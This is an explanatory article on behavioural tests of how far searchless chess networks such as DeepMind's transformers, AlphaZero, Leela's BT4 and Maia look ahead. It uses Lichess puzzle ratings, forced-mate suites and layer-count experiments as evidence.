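# Behavioural tests for calculation depth in searchless chess models

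## Searchless chess models and what it means to look ahead

A searchless chess model is a neural network that chooses a move without exploring a tree of possible continuations. Ordinary chess programs examine thousands or millions of future positions before each move. A searchless model takes in the current position, performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and outputs either a move or a set of numbers that a simple rule uses to pick one. The best of these models play better than nearly all humans, which raises the question of whether they look ahead internally, and how far. Some researchers investigate this by studying the network's inner workings, while others give it positions with known solutions and draw conclusions from the moves it plays.

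### What search does for an engine

A conventional engine combines search with evaluation. The search generates every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on for a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side). An evaluation function then scores each final position, perhaps by counting material and checking the safety of the kings. The program works backwards through the tree, assuming that White always chooses the move that leads to the highest score for White and Black the move that leads to the lowest. It then plays the move that guarantees the best result against best defence.

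A chess program with a crude evaluation can play well if it also searches. *A Modest Chess Engine* (2010) describes a hobby program that searches four plies with a fairly simple evaluation, and neither its author nor the author's friends could beat it. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so four plies produce about 800,000 sequences. The evaluation doesn't have to detect an undefended queen, because the search captures it one ply later and the material count changes. Without search, the evaluation has to account for the undefended queen from the arrangement of the pieces alone, along with every fork and mating attack that a deeper search would have exposed.

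DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) and its open-source re-creation, Leela Chess Zero, use a more selective method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A policy network gives each legal move a probability, a value network estimates the result of the game, and the search uses both to choose which moves to explore. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) give the rule in *Beyond Search-Imitation*: at each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the largest Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after the move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves at that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy favours and gradually shifts towards those with better results.

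Without the search tree, the policy and the value network remain, and either can choose a move by itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much weaker play is without the tree, using a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent scores about 64% against them.

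| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds well over 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela, even compared with the stronger of each program's two searchless versions. But Leela's value network without search comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search.

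### Three rules for picking a move

Ruoss and colleagues set out three ways to turn a network's output into a move.

- **Policy.** The network receives the position once and outputs a probability for each move. The model plays the most probable legal one.
- **Action value.** The network receives the position together with one candidate move and estimates the chance of winning after it. The program repeats this for every legal move *a* in the position *s* and plays the one with the highest estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*).
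- **State value.** The program makes each legal move on the board and gives the network the position *s′* that results. Since it is then the opponent's turn, the program plays the move with the lowest estimate *V*(*s′*).

The state-value rule is a one-ply search. A program uses the rules of chess to generate the next positions, evaluates each and takes the best. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes such players as "emulating a search of depth 1". The action-value rule is harder to classify. It also compares all the legal moves, with one pass through the network for each, and Miłosz and colleagues class it as a one-ply lookup too. But the network always receives the current board and has to compute the effect of the candidate move itself.

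This matters when measuring depth because the state-value rule itself adds one ply of lookahead, so a network with none of its own will still behave like a one-ply searcher. The policy rule adds no lookahead. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a single network under both rules. It reached a rating of 2374 using its policy and 2466 using its values, which took about twenty times the computation per move.

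Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind first released their work in February 2024 under the title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The Leela project responded the same month with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), which reported that Leela's latest networks beat DeepMind's largest one on hard puzzles when each chose the legal move with the best value. In the revised version of its paper, DeepMind concedes that Leela's networks are stronger without search, so its model was not the strongest searchless player even when it appeared. DeepMind did show that plain supervised learning, on labels from a conventional engine, can bring a fairly standard network most of the way to that strength.

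The word "grandmaster" also needs care. DeepMind's largest model earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but 2299 in the tournament against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to say "master", and point out that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, which would be necessary to settle a claim to grandmaster strength.

### The networks and their training

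DeepMind's transformers come in three sizes, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. To train them, Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16, the leading conventional engine, search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion action values. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted each score *c* into a winning percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·*c*)), so an extra pawn corresponds to about 59%. They set every forced mate to 100%, however long it was. The network sorts each move into one of 128 bins between 0 and 100%, and the model plays the move with the highest expected value. Its input is a line of text that encodes the current board, whose turn it is, castling rights and a few counters, but no earlier positions.

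The same team also trained small versions on state values and on Stockfish's preferred moves. The action-value version performed best, but largely because each position supplies one label per legal move, which gives it far more training data. Most of the gap closed when the researchers equalised the amount of data, so the study's ranking of the three rules is weak evidence about which suits a searchless player best.

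**AlphaZero's networks** learned from 44 million games that the program played against itself using search. The policy learned to predict what share of the search each move would receive, and the value network learned to predict the result of the game. The architecture was convolutional, so at each layer a square exchanges information only with its neighbours. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the same design made Leela's earlier networks poor at spotting ideas that involve distant squares, and that the project moved to transformers, in which any square can use information from any other directly.

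**Leela's networks** have the same targets as AlphaZero's. The policy learns to match the search's visit counts (the n in the formula above), and the value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes a further output, the number of plies left in the game. Two versions recur in the research. The older, T82, has 109 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues list it as convolutional, but this looks like a mistake, because *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines its internals and describes a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. The newer, BT4, has 191 million parameters and follows the Chessformer design of Monroe and colleagues. It represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square, and each token encodes the contents of its square in the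 current position and the previous seven.

The history input can complicate a test because a composed problem has no earlier positions to supply, whereas a puzzle from a real game has seven. The usual remedy is to repeat the earliest available position, but such input was rare in training outside the first moves of a game. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining T82 to use only the current board.

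All of these networks learned from the results of search, even though they play without searching. Stockfish's label for a move already sums up many plies of analysis, and so do Leela's visit counts. A network that reproduced its labels perfectly would play as if it had searched, whatever computation it used internally.

### Lookahead, calculation, search and pattern recognition

Jenner and colleagues use a puzzle that helps to separate these terms. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A network might come to play the knight move in several ways.

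The network might rely on *pattern recognition*. In training, positions with a similar arrangement of knight, rook and king tended to have that best move, so the network gives it a high probability and need not represent the rook's later move at all. Or it might use *lookahead*, meaning any use of information about particular later moves, such as the fact that the rook will be able to reach h4. *Calculation* would further require the network to play the three plies forward internally and judge that the final position is mate. *Search* would require it to do this for several continuations and compare them systematically.

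Jenner and colleagues claim to have found lookahead along a single line of play, in positions they selected as likely to need it. They state that they did not test for search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported signs that Leela's network contains information about moves up to seven ahead and about more than one line.

Researchers disagree about whether these terms mark points on a single scale, because a pattern can span several moves. A network may have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work *when a rook can later get to the h-file*, which uses information about a future move without any general procedure for playing moves forward. By the definitions above, this counts as lookahead but not as calculation. One view is that there must still be a turning point. Pattern recognition improves by storing more patterns, whereas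 an algorithm needs little stored knowledge because it runs on any position, so a network that had really learned to search should be able to discard much of what it had memorised. The opposing view is that there is only a continuum from a lookup table to brute-force search with no heuristics, and that strong networks sit far from both ends with no obvious line to cross in between. If the first view is right, it makes sense to ask which side of the line a network is on, but if the second is right, a test can at most describe how success varies from one kind of position to another.

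### What each hypothesis predicts

A program that searches exactly four plies and recognises checkmate will find every mate in two but detect no mate in three. Forcing mate in N moves takes 2N − 1 plies, so a mate in two takes three plies and a mate in three takes five. The program's success rate stays perfect as required depth (the number of plies needed to prove the move right) rises to four, then drops abruptly to whatever its evaluation gets right by luck. Strange positions don't change this limit, because the search works just as well with five knights on the board as in a standard middlegame.

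The success of a pattern-based evaluator should instead depend on how often it met similar positions in training and whether the usual verdict holds in this one. It should solve long combinations of a standard type easily but have difficulty with short, bizarre ones. The hardest positions should be those that look like a familiar win but differ in one detail that changes the result.

Neither prediction holds exactly in real positions. A shallow search often finds the right move without reaching the positions that show why it is right. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) sorted about 10,000 puzzles by the depth at which a chess engine finds the answer. The engine already played the right move at depth 1 on 7,748 of them, and only 145 required a depth of ten or more. The cliff would therefore hardly show on an ordinary set of puzzles. Real searches also vary in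 depth from line to line. Most engines follow captures beyond their nominal depth, and MCTS searches some lines much more deeply than others, so a network that had learned something similar would not stop at a fixed ply either.

The pattern hypothesis also predicts that scores will decline with depth, because longer combinations are rarer in games and offer more places where a small change in the position spoils them. A gradual decline as solutions get longer therefore fits both a network that calculates with occasional errors and one that only recognises patterns. Distinguishing between them requires test positions in which deeper solutions are not also less familiar.

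Single failures are also hard to interpret. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a position where White's queen can capture on h7 with checkmate. BT4's policy gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture with check 35.8%, so under the policy rule the network misses a mate in one. No searcher that recognises checkmate would do this, even at a depth of one ply. The miss is evidence against BT4's policy working like a small conventional engine with a fixed horizon, but it doesn't show that the network never looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies puzzles in which Leela's middle layers settle on the correct move but the final output is a different one, so a network that plays a wrong move may have found the right one in an earlier layer.

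## Puzzles rated by how often people solve them

The chess website Lichess offers several million tactical puzzles. Each is a position from a real game with a single correct line of play, and each has a difficulty rating based on the successes and failures of the people who have tried it. Researchers can compare a searchless model's moves with the recorded solutions and plot its success rate against puzzle difficulty. The plot is only a rough measure of how far ahead the model calculates. Harder puzzles tend to be deeper, but the connection is loose, and the usual way of scoring the puzzles weakens it further.

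### The 10,000-puzzle test

Ruoss and colleagues tested DeepMind's transformers, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish on 10,000 Lichess puzzles rated from 399 to 2867. They measured whole-line accuracy, so a system got credit for a puzzle only if it played every move of the solution.

| Player | Search | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
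| Transformer, 136M | No | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270M | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela (T82), policy only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela (T82), value only | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela (T82), 400 simulations | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |
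| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 100.0% | 2935 |

The largest transformer, AlphaZero with search and Leela's value network solve almost the same share of the puzzles, although their tournament ratings differ by up to 171 points. With 10,000 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points from chance alone. Leela with search does clearly better than all three, failing on about 40 puzzles compared with about 410 for its value network alone.

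AlphaZero and Leela both make about 60% fewer errors when they choose moves by value instead of by policy. Some of the improvement comes from the ply of lookahead built into the state-value rule, but it is hard to say how much, because choosing by value also uses a different network output.

Whole-line accuracy is a less demanding test of planning than it sounds, because the model never has to commit to a line in advance. It picks a move, receives the position after the opponent's recorded reply, and starts afresh. In a three-move solution, each decision is two plies closer to the end than the one before. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their model's success depends entirely on value estimates good enough to follow greedily.

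The starting positions of 1.33% of the puzzles also occur in the transformers' training data, so memorising exact positions can explain at most 1.33 percentage points of a score. Near-copies are harder to rule out. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* tested copying from similar positions, using three million training puzzles and 10,000 others for testing. Playing the move from the most similar training position gave the right first move on 18.6% of the test puzzles. The success rate was 52.9% when the two positions differed on at most four squares and 8.7% when they differed on 13 to 16. DeepMind's training set is much larger and consists of ordinary game positions, so its figures would differ, but crude copying is unlikely to get anywhere near 95%. Neither these results nor the overlap figure can show how much a network would gain from similar positions if it had learned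 which differences matter.

Ruoss and colleagues also grouped the puzzles by rating. Stockfish does best in every group, followed by Leela, AlphaZero with search, and the largest transformer, which nearly matches AlphaZero. The strong players solve almost all the easy puzzles, and the gaps between their scores widen as the rating rises.

### How a puzzle gets its rating

Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* describes every attempt at a puzzle as a game between the solver and the puzzle. When the solver finds the solution, their rating rises and the puzzle's falls, and the reverse happens when they fail. Lichess calculates these ratings with Glicko-2, which it also uses for ordinary games. Glicko-2 works much like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. To make the puzzles, Lichess had Stockfish search 40 million nodes per position and kept positions with one clear solution.

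Solvers rated 2000 fail a puzzle rated 2000 about half the time. The rating formula doesn't directly use the length of the solution or the reason people fail. They may have miscalculated a long line or never considered the first move.

The ratings are also imprecise. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) describes 4.2 million Lichess puzzles with a mean rating of 1516 and a standard deviation of 543. Most have a rating deviation, Glicko-2's measure of uncertainty, between 80 and 90. A puzzle rated 2000 with a deviation of 85 could easily belong anywhere from about 1830 to 2170. For puzzles that few people have tried, the deviation often exceeds 200. Björkqvist's *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles* reports a cluster of puzzles near 1500, where every puzzle starts, and notes that extreme ratings take many attempts to settle. The imprecision matters most for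 strong models, because the puzzles they fail tend to be at the top of the scale.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against rating

Under the Elo formula, a solver with rating *R* solves a puzzle with rating *D* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *R*)/400)).

For a solver rated 2400, the formula predicts success on 50% of puzzles rated 2400, 76% of those rated 2200 and 91% of those rated 2000, but 24% of those rated 2600 and 9% of those rated 2800. Each 200-point increase in puzzle rating multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving divided by the chance of failing) by 10^(−1/2), or about 0.316.

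An ordinary solver's accuracy falls from 91% to 9% as puzzle ratings rise by 800 points, even with no fixed limit on how far the solver can see. A model whose accuracy curve has the same shape is behaving like an ordinary solver of a given rating, which doesn't show how deeply it calculates. The height of the curve doesn't show this either, since a model could reach the same rating by calculating well or by judging positions well.

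A steeper curve would mean that the model solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and very little beyond it. A fixed horizon could cause this if rating closely followed required depth, but so could greater consistency. People sometimes miss easy puzzles through haste, while a network that always gives the same answer to the same position doesn't have such occasional lapses.

A flatter curve would suggest that different things make puzzles hard for the model and for human solvers. The model would miss some puzzles that most people solve and solve others that most people miss. But averaging over models of different strengths also flattens any curve, and so do errors in the ratings, because they put some puzzles in the wrong group.

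In the available measurements, success falls more slowly with puzzle rating than the Elo formula predicts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which received a position with a list of legal moves and had to name the best one. Their accuracy fell as the human ratings rose, with a correlation across 200-point rating groups of −0.94 for puzzles of one or two moves and −0.996 for puzzles of three to five moves. But each 200-point increase multiplied the odds of success by 0.72 for the short puzzles and 0.45 for the long ones, whereas Elo predicts 0.316. It isn't clear whether length explains the difference between short and long puzzles, because all the short ones were rated below 2000 and all the long ones 2000 or above.

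Language models are a rather different kind of player, and some of them reason in text before answering. The image-generating model in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* is closer to searchless chess networks, because it marks its move on a picture of the board without trying out alternatives. It solved 89.8% of the puzzles rated below 1000 and 3.8% of those above 2500. Its odds of solving a puzzle therefore fall by a factor of about 220 over at least 1,500 rating points. Each 200 points multiplies the odds by about 0.49 or more, so this curve is also flatter than Elo predicts. A sharp horizon that coincided with human difficulty would have produced a steeper curve. A horizon is still possible, because puzzles of very different depths can have the same rating.

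### Why rating is not required depth

A puzzle can be short and still hard. Suppose the winning move is a retreat that threatens nothing obvious but leaves the opponent with no good answer. The proof may take only three or five plies, but many solvers will look at checks and captures and never consider the retreat. The puzzle's rating rises each time one of them fails.

Puzzles with long forced lines can have low ratings. If every move is a natural check and the opponent has only one legal reply each time, a solver can play the whole solution without seeing the end of it. Lichess puzzles may also stop before the advantage is visible on the board. In one such puzzle, the intuitive moves are correct and the rating is fairly low, although fully justifying them requires finding a mate in 11.

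On average, higher-rated puzzles require deeper calculation. *Analysing the 125,262 puzzles in the lichess puzzle set* (2018) found this trend, with a very large spread, in an older collection that Lichess has since replaced. In the newer *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, the 462 test puzzles on which Stockfish needed a depth of six or more to choose the right move had a mean rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the rest of the set.

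Attempts to predict the ratings also suggest that they depend on much more than solution length. Björkqvist's winning entry in a 2025 contest to estimate a puzzle's rating from its starting position and solution used the number of moves in the solution. It also used the number of legal moves, checks and captures available, the mobility and safety of the pieces, whether the right move accepts a sacrifice, and how much searching Stockfish needs to find it. Other important inputs were the probabilities that various chess networks, without search, give to the correct moves. We can't tell from this list how much each input contributes. But even with all of them, the entry's root mean squared error was about 230 rating points, and solution length alone is unlikely to do better.

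*Think Fast* (2026) used clock times from Lichess games to estimate how long people need for chess puzzles. It excluded puzzles rated above 1800 because thinking time levels off at high ratings. This plateau is weak evidence that higher ratings reflect more than the number of plies to calculate, since extra plies would probably take people longer. The evidence is weak because players in a real game have limited time and may not realise that there is anything to find.

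Solution length has a separate problem as a measure of depth. A model must get every move in the line right to solve a puzzle, so its score can fall with length even if it is equally accurate at every depth. For example, a model that gets 98% of moves right, with independent errors, will solve about 94% of three-move puzzles and 90% of five-move puzzles.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern. The better of its two models solved 92.2% of puzzles with a one-move solution, 49.4% with two moves, 25.8% with three and 12.3% with four or more. Between the last two groups, whole-line accuracy falls by about half, but first-move accuracy hardly changes, at 57.4% and 57.1%. The longer puzzles gave the model more chances to make a mistake after the first move.

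The researchers also sorted first-move accuracy by the depth at which Stockfish first chooses the solution. The same model found 69.2% of the first moves that Stockfish plays at depth 1, 47.5% at depths 2–3, 44.1% at depths 4–5, 41.0% at depths 6–9 and 44.8% at depth 10 or more. Accuracy dropped once the answer was no longer the engine's immediate choice, then changed little. Much of the drop seems to reflect how hard the puzzles are for people. Among puzzles with similar ratings, the model did only 2.4 percentage points worse on those that needed a depth of six or more, though the other model did 8.3 points worse.

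These engine depths understate the depth required. Even at depth 1, Stockfish chooses moves using an evaluation trained on deeper searches. A simple rule (play a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check) finds only 42.3% of the moves that Stockfish finds at depth 1. With that reservation, the flat results from depth 2 onwards are what one would expect if the model relies on recognising good moves rather than calculating up to a limit.

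### Adding layers to the network

If a network plays moves forward internally, it presumably needs several layers, because a transformer's layers work one after another. Ruoss and colleagues reasoned that a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so that a network with more layers could follow longer lines. To test the effect of adding layers, they trained small networks with 2 to 32 layers and adjusted the width to keep the number of parameters constant. Each network learned from one million games and attempted the first 1,000 puzzles of the test.

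| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that performance improves with depth until about 16 layers. The data support a large improvement between two and eight layers, but they provide little evidence about further improvement beyond eight, because a score near 80% on 1,000 puzzles has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. An eight-layer network in another part of the same study scored 83.3%, higher than any score in this comparison.

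Oddly, the four-layer network does worse than the two-layer one on both puzzles and ordinary game positions, so an unlucky selection of puzzles can't be the cause. The training run may have gone badly, or the combination of width and depth may have been a poor one. Either possibility is a reason not to read much into the exact shape of the curve.

Even a clear rise in score with added layers would be ambiguous. The extra layers could help a network calculate moves ahead, but they could equally help it work out which pieces are pinned, which squares are defended and whether the king can escape. A single overall score can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show whether added layers help more on puzzles that require deeper calculation. The number of parameters was also held constant, so the 32-layer network is the narrowest, and its narrowness may have cancelled out any benefit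 of the additional layers.

The three main transformers allow a rough comparison of the effects of width and layer count. The models with 9 and 136 million parameters both have eight layers, but the larger is four times as wide and scores 5.6 percentage points higher on puzzles. The largest model keeps that width, doubles the layers to 16, and scores another 0.9 points higher. The smallest model had more room for improvement, but its comparison with the middle model shows that a large gain is possible without adding layers.

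Ruoss and colleagues also varied how long Stockfish spent on each training label. Networks trained on labels from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds of analysis solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles, respectively. Ten times as much search made no clear difference, probably because these small networks already couldn't reproduce everything in the labels from shorter analysis.

### Networks that imitate human players

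Most of the networks above learned from strong engines. The Maia project instead trained networks to predict human moves, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Stronger players are generally better at calculating, so comparing these networks might show whether a network can pick up any of that skill just by imitating moves.

*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* compared the networks for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. To ensure reliable puzzle ratings, the experimenter used the 20,552 Lichess puzzles with at least 20,000 attempts, and divided them into rating bands 300 points wide. The networks chose their moves without search. The experimenter calculated each network's performance rating both by counting only complete solutions and by counting every puzzle where at least the first move was right.

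| Network | Performance rating, whole line | Performance rating, first move |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1336 | 1411 |
| Maia 1500 | 1362 | 1434 |
| Maia 1900 | 1363 | 1435 |

The first and last networks imitate players 800 points apart, but the networks' puzzle performance differs by a strikingly small 27 points. Puzzle ratings and game ratings aren't on quite the same scale, so we can't conclude that the 1100 network is 236 points better than the players it imitates.

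One reading is that stronger players owe much of their advantage in puzzles to calculation, and that a network can't acquire this from their moves alone. But averaging could also narrow the gap, because different players blunder in different ways, and a network that plays the most common choice of thousands of 1100-rated players avoids most of their individual blunders. The experimenter also found that the Lichess accounts running the 1100 and 1900 networks had ratings within 200 points of each other. In whole games too, then, the networks are much closer in strength than their names suggest, which makes it harder to attribute the narrow gap in puzzles to calculation in particular.

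The networks did better on puzzles from openings and middlegames than on endgames. The experimenter had expected this, because the human games used for training contain fewer endgame positions. The result fits the idea that familiarity matters, though the experimenter didn't check whether the endgame puzzles also needed longer calculation.

### Scores near the ceiling

The 10,000-puzzle test no longer separates the best searchless models very well. Monroe and colleagues report that their Chessformer solves 93.5% of the puzzles by policy and 97.2% by value, and they describe the set as approaching saturation. Monroe and Chalmers had already reached 93.5% and 97.6% in 2024 with an earlier 243-million-parameter Chessformer. In both models, choosing moves by value instead of policy more than halves the number of unsolved puzzles.

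Faulty puzzles probably explain few of the remaining errors. In the separate set of 10,000 puzzles used for *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Stockfish found an equally good alternative to the recorded move in only 0.2% of starting positions and 0.7% of later ones. Stockfish also scored 100%, after rounding, on DeepMind's set, which indicates that the recorded solutions there are sound.

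Small differences between the leading scores mean little. Ruoss and colleagues report that their largest transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles. When Monroe and colleagues ran the published model on the same puzzles, it solved 94.2%, and Monroe and Chalmers list it at 93.5%. A model that solves 97.2% fails only about 280 puzzles, too few to divide reliably by rating, length and type of position at once.

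## Forced mates sorted by length

Forced mates give a cleaner scale of depth than puzzle ratings, and Lichess has enough of them to test each length separately. A mate in N takes 2N − 1 plies to prove. The proof ends in checkmate, so it doesn't depend on judging how much extra material is enough to win. In other puzzles, a program with a good evaluation may detect a winning position several plies earlier than one with a crude evaluation, so it's hard to say how much depth the puzzle requires.

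Mate length measures how many moves it takes to prove a forced mate, but a player can find the right move without working out the proof. Long mates are also less common than short ones. The 10,000 test puzzles in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* include 944 mates in two, 313 mates in three and only 90 longer mates. A fall in accuracy with length could therefore reflect less training on long mates as well as a limit on calculation.

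### Accuracy from mate in one to mate in five

Lin and colleagues built a suite of Lichess mate puzzles to measure how well Leela's BT4 network plays from its policy alone. The suite has 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and 5,000 from the puzzles that Lichess labels as mate in five. Because that label also covers longer mates, Miłosz and colleagues kept the positions for the four shorter lengths but replaced the last group with all 4,465 Lichess puzzles in which the forced mate takes exactly five moves.

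They tested the same release of BT4 and gave it the actual preceding moves of each game, since that is the kind of input it was trained on. The network played its most probable move at each turn. A puzzle counted as solved only if each of its moves kept the forced mate. If several moves did so, any of them was accepted.

| Mate in | Plies in the proof | Puzzles | Solved | Margin of error (points) |
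|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 99.94% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 20,000 | 98.82% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5 | 20,000 | 92.58% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 7 | 20,000 | 77.16% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 9 | 4,465 | 58.01% | 1.45 |

The network fails on about 12 of the 20,000 mates in one and about 4,570 of the 20,000 mates in four. Each drop in accuracy in the table is many times larger than its margin of error, so the decline is real, and it gets steeper as the mates get longer.

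Lin and colleagues had earlier reported scores of 99.6%, 97.0%, 89.0%, 77.6% and 70.7% for the same network on mates in one to five. These are lower than the later study's scores for mates in two and three but much higher for mates in five, even though Lin and colleagues' last group may include some longer mates. They don't state their scoring rule. They may have scored only the first move, which would raise scores most on long mates, but accepted only the recorded solution or left out the game history, either of which could lower scores slightly at every length. The later study's scores are easier to interpret because it states its rule. Both sets of scores fall steadily as mates get longer, with no length at which the network suddenly stops finding them.

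### A missed mate in one

BT4 failed only 12 times in 20,000, so it must rarely miss a mate in one. One exception is the position described earlier, where the network gives more probability to a pawn capture than to a queen capture on h7 that gives checkmate. Lin and colleagues used it as their main case study and changed parts of the network's computation to see what the choice depended on.

Queen to h7 is checkmate because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there and Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend the square. The network uses both facts. When the researchers blocked some of the information passing from the bishop's square to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger intervention on the same components reduced it to 0.7%. When they made the network treat h7 as though the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

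BT4's choice of move also depends on facts that shouldn't matter. White's pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. When the researchers removed this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Their explanation is that the network overvalues defensive considerations, so it is less likely to move the queen when the pawn makes it safe where it stands. A program that played the queen capture and checked the resulting position would find mate with or without the pawn. In this position, at least, BT4 seems to weigh reasons for and against a move without giving checkmate the absolute priority it has in a search. The researchers chose the position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens in longer mates.

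### The chance of playing the whole solution

Accuracy depends only on which move comes first in the network's ranking. It treats a policy that gives the right move 90% the same as one that gives it 35%, provided no other move has more. Miłosz and colleagues therefore also measured *solution probability*, the chance of playing the entire winning line if the network picked each move at random according to its policy. For a solution with moves *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, played from positions *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is

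π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × … × π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to move *a* in position *s*. If several moves win in one of the positions, the calculation adds their probabilities together.

The researchers averaged the network's solution probabilities across puzzles using the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive than an ordinary average to probabilities near zero. In their example, three puzzles have solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001, which give an ordinary average of 0.600 but a geometric mean of 0.093.

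BT4's solution probability is 0.915 for mates in one, 0.819 for mates in two, 0.615 for mates in three, 0.344 for mates in four and 0.161 for mates in five. The figure for mates in one is surprisingly low for a network that almost always ranks a mating move first. In one endgame from the study, only one of the 24 legal moves is mate. BT4 gives that move a probability of 68.7%, and a rook check that doesn't mate 26.6%. It plays the mate under the usual rule of choosing the most probable move, but would miss it nearly a third of the time if it sampled its moves.

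### Correcting for the length of the line

As with ordinary puzzles, both measures fall partly because longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong. But the later choices are easier, because each correct move shortens the remaining mate. In a mate in five, the correct first move and the best defence leave a mate in four, then a mate in three. A simple calculation can separate the difficulty of finding the first move from the difficulty of finishing the mate.

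Let *A*ₙ be whole-line accuracy for mates in N, and let *F*ₙ be the accuracy of the first move alone. Then

*A*ₙ = *F*ₙ × (the chance of completing the line after a correct first move).

If the positions that follow the first move are as hard as the suite's mates in N − 1, the second factor is about *A*ₙ₋₁ and first-move accuracy is about *A*ₙ / *A*ₙ₋₁. For mates in five, this gives 58.01 / 77.16, or 75.2%. The same division works for solution probability.

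| Mate in | Whole-line accuracy | Implied first-move accuracy | Solution probability | Implied first-move probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.94% | 99.9% | 0.915 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.82% | 98.9% | 0.819 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 92.58% | 93.7% | 0.615 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 77.16% | 83.3% | 0.344 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 58.01% | 75.2% | 0.161 | 0.47 |

The implied figures are calculated from the published scores for illustration; Miłosz and colleagues do not report them. Based on these figures, line length seems to account for part of the fall but not most of it. If the network found the first move of every longer mate as reliably as it finds the first move of a mate in two, it would still solve about 95.5% of mates in five, but it actually solves 58.0%.

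The assumption about the follow-up positions may well be wrong. Whatever lets a network find a difficult first move probably helps it find the next move too. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports an effect of this kind in its image-generating model, which got first moves and later moves each right about 63% of the time. If its errors had been independent, the model would have solved 33.1% of whole puzzles, but it solved 38.3%. If BT4 behaves similarly, it completes more of the mates it starts correctly than the suite's scores imply, and its true first-move accuracy is lower than the table suggests. For example, if it completed 85% of the mates in five that it started correctly, its first-move accuracy on mates in five would be about 68%. That accuracy can't be lower than 58.0%, because the network must get the first move right to solve the puzzle.

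The correction is a little safer for solution probability. The geometric mean of a product equals the product of the geometric means, so a correlation between success on one move and success on the next doesn't affect the result. The calculation still requires the follow-up positions to be typical mates of their length.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* reports measured first-move scores for a much weaker player, which we can compare with the estimates. The better of its two image-based models found the first move in 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two, 76.7% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer mates. Accuracy declines even though only the first move counts, so the decline isn't due to longer lines giving the model more chances to err. The last group has only 90 puzzles, so its score has a margin of error of about ten points. That score is still no worse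 than the model's 57.5% on puzzles that don't end in mate, so long mates aren't unusually hard for it compared with other tactics.

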